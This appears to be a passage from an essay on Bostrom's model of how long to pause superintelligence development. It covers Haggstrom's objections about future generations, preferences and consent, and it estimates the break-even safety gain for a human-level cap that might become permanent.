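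An invented example shows why this favours a short, late pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when human-level AI arrives. Research halves the risk in the first year after that, but cuts it by only 5% in every other year, before or after. Pausing for one year once the system exists reduces the risk from 20% to 10%. A second year would reduce it to 9.5%, and so would an extra year of research before the system existed. Either extra year would lower the risk by half a percentage point, while about 0.8% of people would die during that year. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some versions he finds it best to speed up development beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

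By this reasoning, a cap at human level would start at about the right stage, because researchers could study systems close to superintelligence, though not superintelligence itself. However, the argument only supports a cap of a few years, not one that becomes entrenched and lasts fifty.

Bostrom also considers a version in which researchers test the system as they make it safer. Instead of fixing a date in advance, people then do better to go ahead if the tests keep going well and wait if they don't. He notes that this helps only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. Under a hardened cap, they don't. His timing formula has no term for such a cap, because he assumes that somebody ends the wait at the best moment. He discusses the danger of a permanent ban separately and never combines it with the calculations.

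### Objections to the premises

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the argument reckless. He objects first that it counts only people alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Extinction would prevent all those generations from existing, whereas a delay of some decades would harm them comparatively little, so counting them would justify much longer waits for even small gains in safety. But a cap that never ended would deprive them of AI's benefits too, so they also have a stake in the exit rule.

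Bostrom says that he has left future generations for later work and that his results don't by themselves support any policy. Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and says the prospect of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares.

His second objection is that the models measure how long and how well people live rather than what they want. Many people care about their descendants or about humanity's survival, and would refuse a large risk of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents. His argument leaves out concern for people who haven't been born.

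Haggstrom's third objection is that nobody should take such a risk without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because better estimates of the risk would not resolve it. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a few companies or governments would choose for everyone whether to take this risk. The same principle also applies to a cap. Someone with a fatal disease might not agree to wait five years, and would be even less likely to agree to a cap that could last fifty.

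Other critics object to the use of averages. A plan that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would produce an average of 42 years, more than the 40 people have now. It would pass Bostrom's simplest test, yet hardly anyone would accept it. It may also be that only people who can afford the treatment would live 1,400 years. And a model that treats death as the worst outcome leaves out worse things AI could do, such as helping a small group to rule everyone else permanently.

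These objections mainly weaken the claim that people should accept very high risks. They do less to weaken the basic comparison, because people will still die during a delay, and a supporter of a cap has to explain why the extra safety is worth those deaths.

### What people would still have under a cap

The estimate of 14.4% is too high in one respect, because it counts everyone who dies under the cap as someone only superintelligence could have saved. Under a cap at human level, scientists could still use AI as capable as skilled people to look for new drugs, and other medical research would continue. The loss is only what superintelligence would add. If research without superintelligence supplied half of the benefit just as soon, the expected loss would be equivalent to about 7% of people missing the whole benefit.

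Medical progress under the cap would also make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of dying than they now face over 10 years. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such progress is. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

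The same delays would affect treatments that a superintelligence discovered. This would slightly increase the loss from a cap, because the cap would postpone the treatments by the same number of years and the people waiting would be older by then. If treatments arrived ten years after developers were free to build superintelligence, people who died in those ten years would miss them with or without a cap. The relevant shares would be F(15) − F(10) and F(60) − F(10), and the expected loss would rise from 14.4% to about 16%.

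Superintelligence might find a way to reverse ageing that no other research would find in time. Ordinary medicine mostly treats one disease at a time, and an old person who survives one soon faces another. At today's rates, the yearly chance of dying is 0.16% at age 30 and 5.9% at 80. Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at 80 would lower the chance at that age to about 4.4%, still 27 times the chance at 30. A therapy that reversed ageing could add far more years, and anyone who died a year before it arrived would get none of them.

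Nobody can tell in advance which of these corrections is larger. Economists could estimate the deaths from Germany's nuclear exit because reactors and coal plants had run for decades, but there is no similar record for superintelligence.

### How much safety the cap must provide

A person who misses the benefits still lives an ordinary life, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would take both that life and the benefits. A cap breaks even when

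fall in the chance of catastrophe = expected share who miss the benefits × (years superintelligence would add ÷ years a catastrophe would take)

If superintelligence would add 20 years to the 40 that people have left, they would lose 20 years by missing it and 60 in a catastrophe. To break even, the cap then has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by a third of 14.4%, or 4.8 percentage points.

| Years superintelligence would add | Reduction needed if the cap is sure to end in year 5 | Reduction needed with a 20% chance of lasting 50 years |
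|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 40 | 1.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 1,360 | 3.8 points | 14 points |

These figures are slightly too high if some risk remains when the cap ends, because people who die before then never face it. Still, on Bostrom's assumption about lifespans, somebody who puts the total risk at 10% should reject the cap in the last column even if it would remove all of that risk. If the same cap were certain to end on time, it would have to remove less than half of the risk to be worth accepting. Making sure that a cap ends on time is therefore worth almost as much to its supporters as a large improvement in safety research.

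The next table shows how high the chance of hardening can be before the cap stops being worthwhile. It uses UN death rates and assumes that the cap is planned to last 5 years but lasts 50 if it hardens, and that people who are alive when superintelligence arrives and survive it live another 1,400 years on average. It also assumes that research keeps reducing the risk for as long as the cap lasts.

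| Risk at the start | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never worthwhile | 2% | 7% |
| 20% | 4% | 13% | 23% |
| 50% | 62% | 82% | 89% |

If superintelligence starts with a 20% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 10% a year, a cap with a 20% chance of becoming permanent does more harm than good by this measure, while one with a 10% chance does more good than harm. If the starting risk is 50%, the cap is worthwhile even if it will probably become permanent. The starting risk affects the result most, and at the lower levels of risk the speed of safety research comes second. Two people who agree on how often temporary limits become permanent can therefore still disagree about the cap, if one puts the starting risk at 10% and the other at 50%.

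Of these inputs, researchers have measured only the death rates. The starting risk, the pace of safety research and the years superintelligence would add are judgements about a system nobody has built. The chance that a temporary cap becomes permanent is the easiest of the unknowns to study, because researchers could count how many past moratoria did. They would still have to decide how closely a cap on AI resembles those moratoria.
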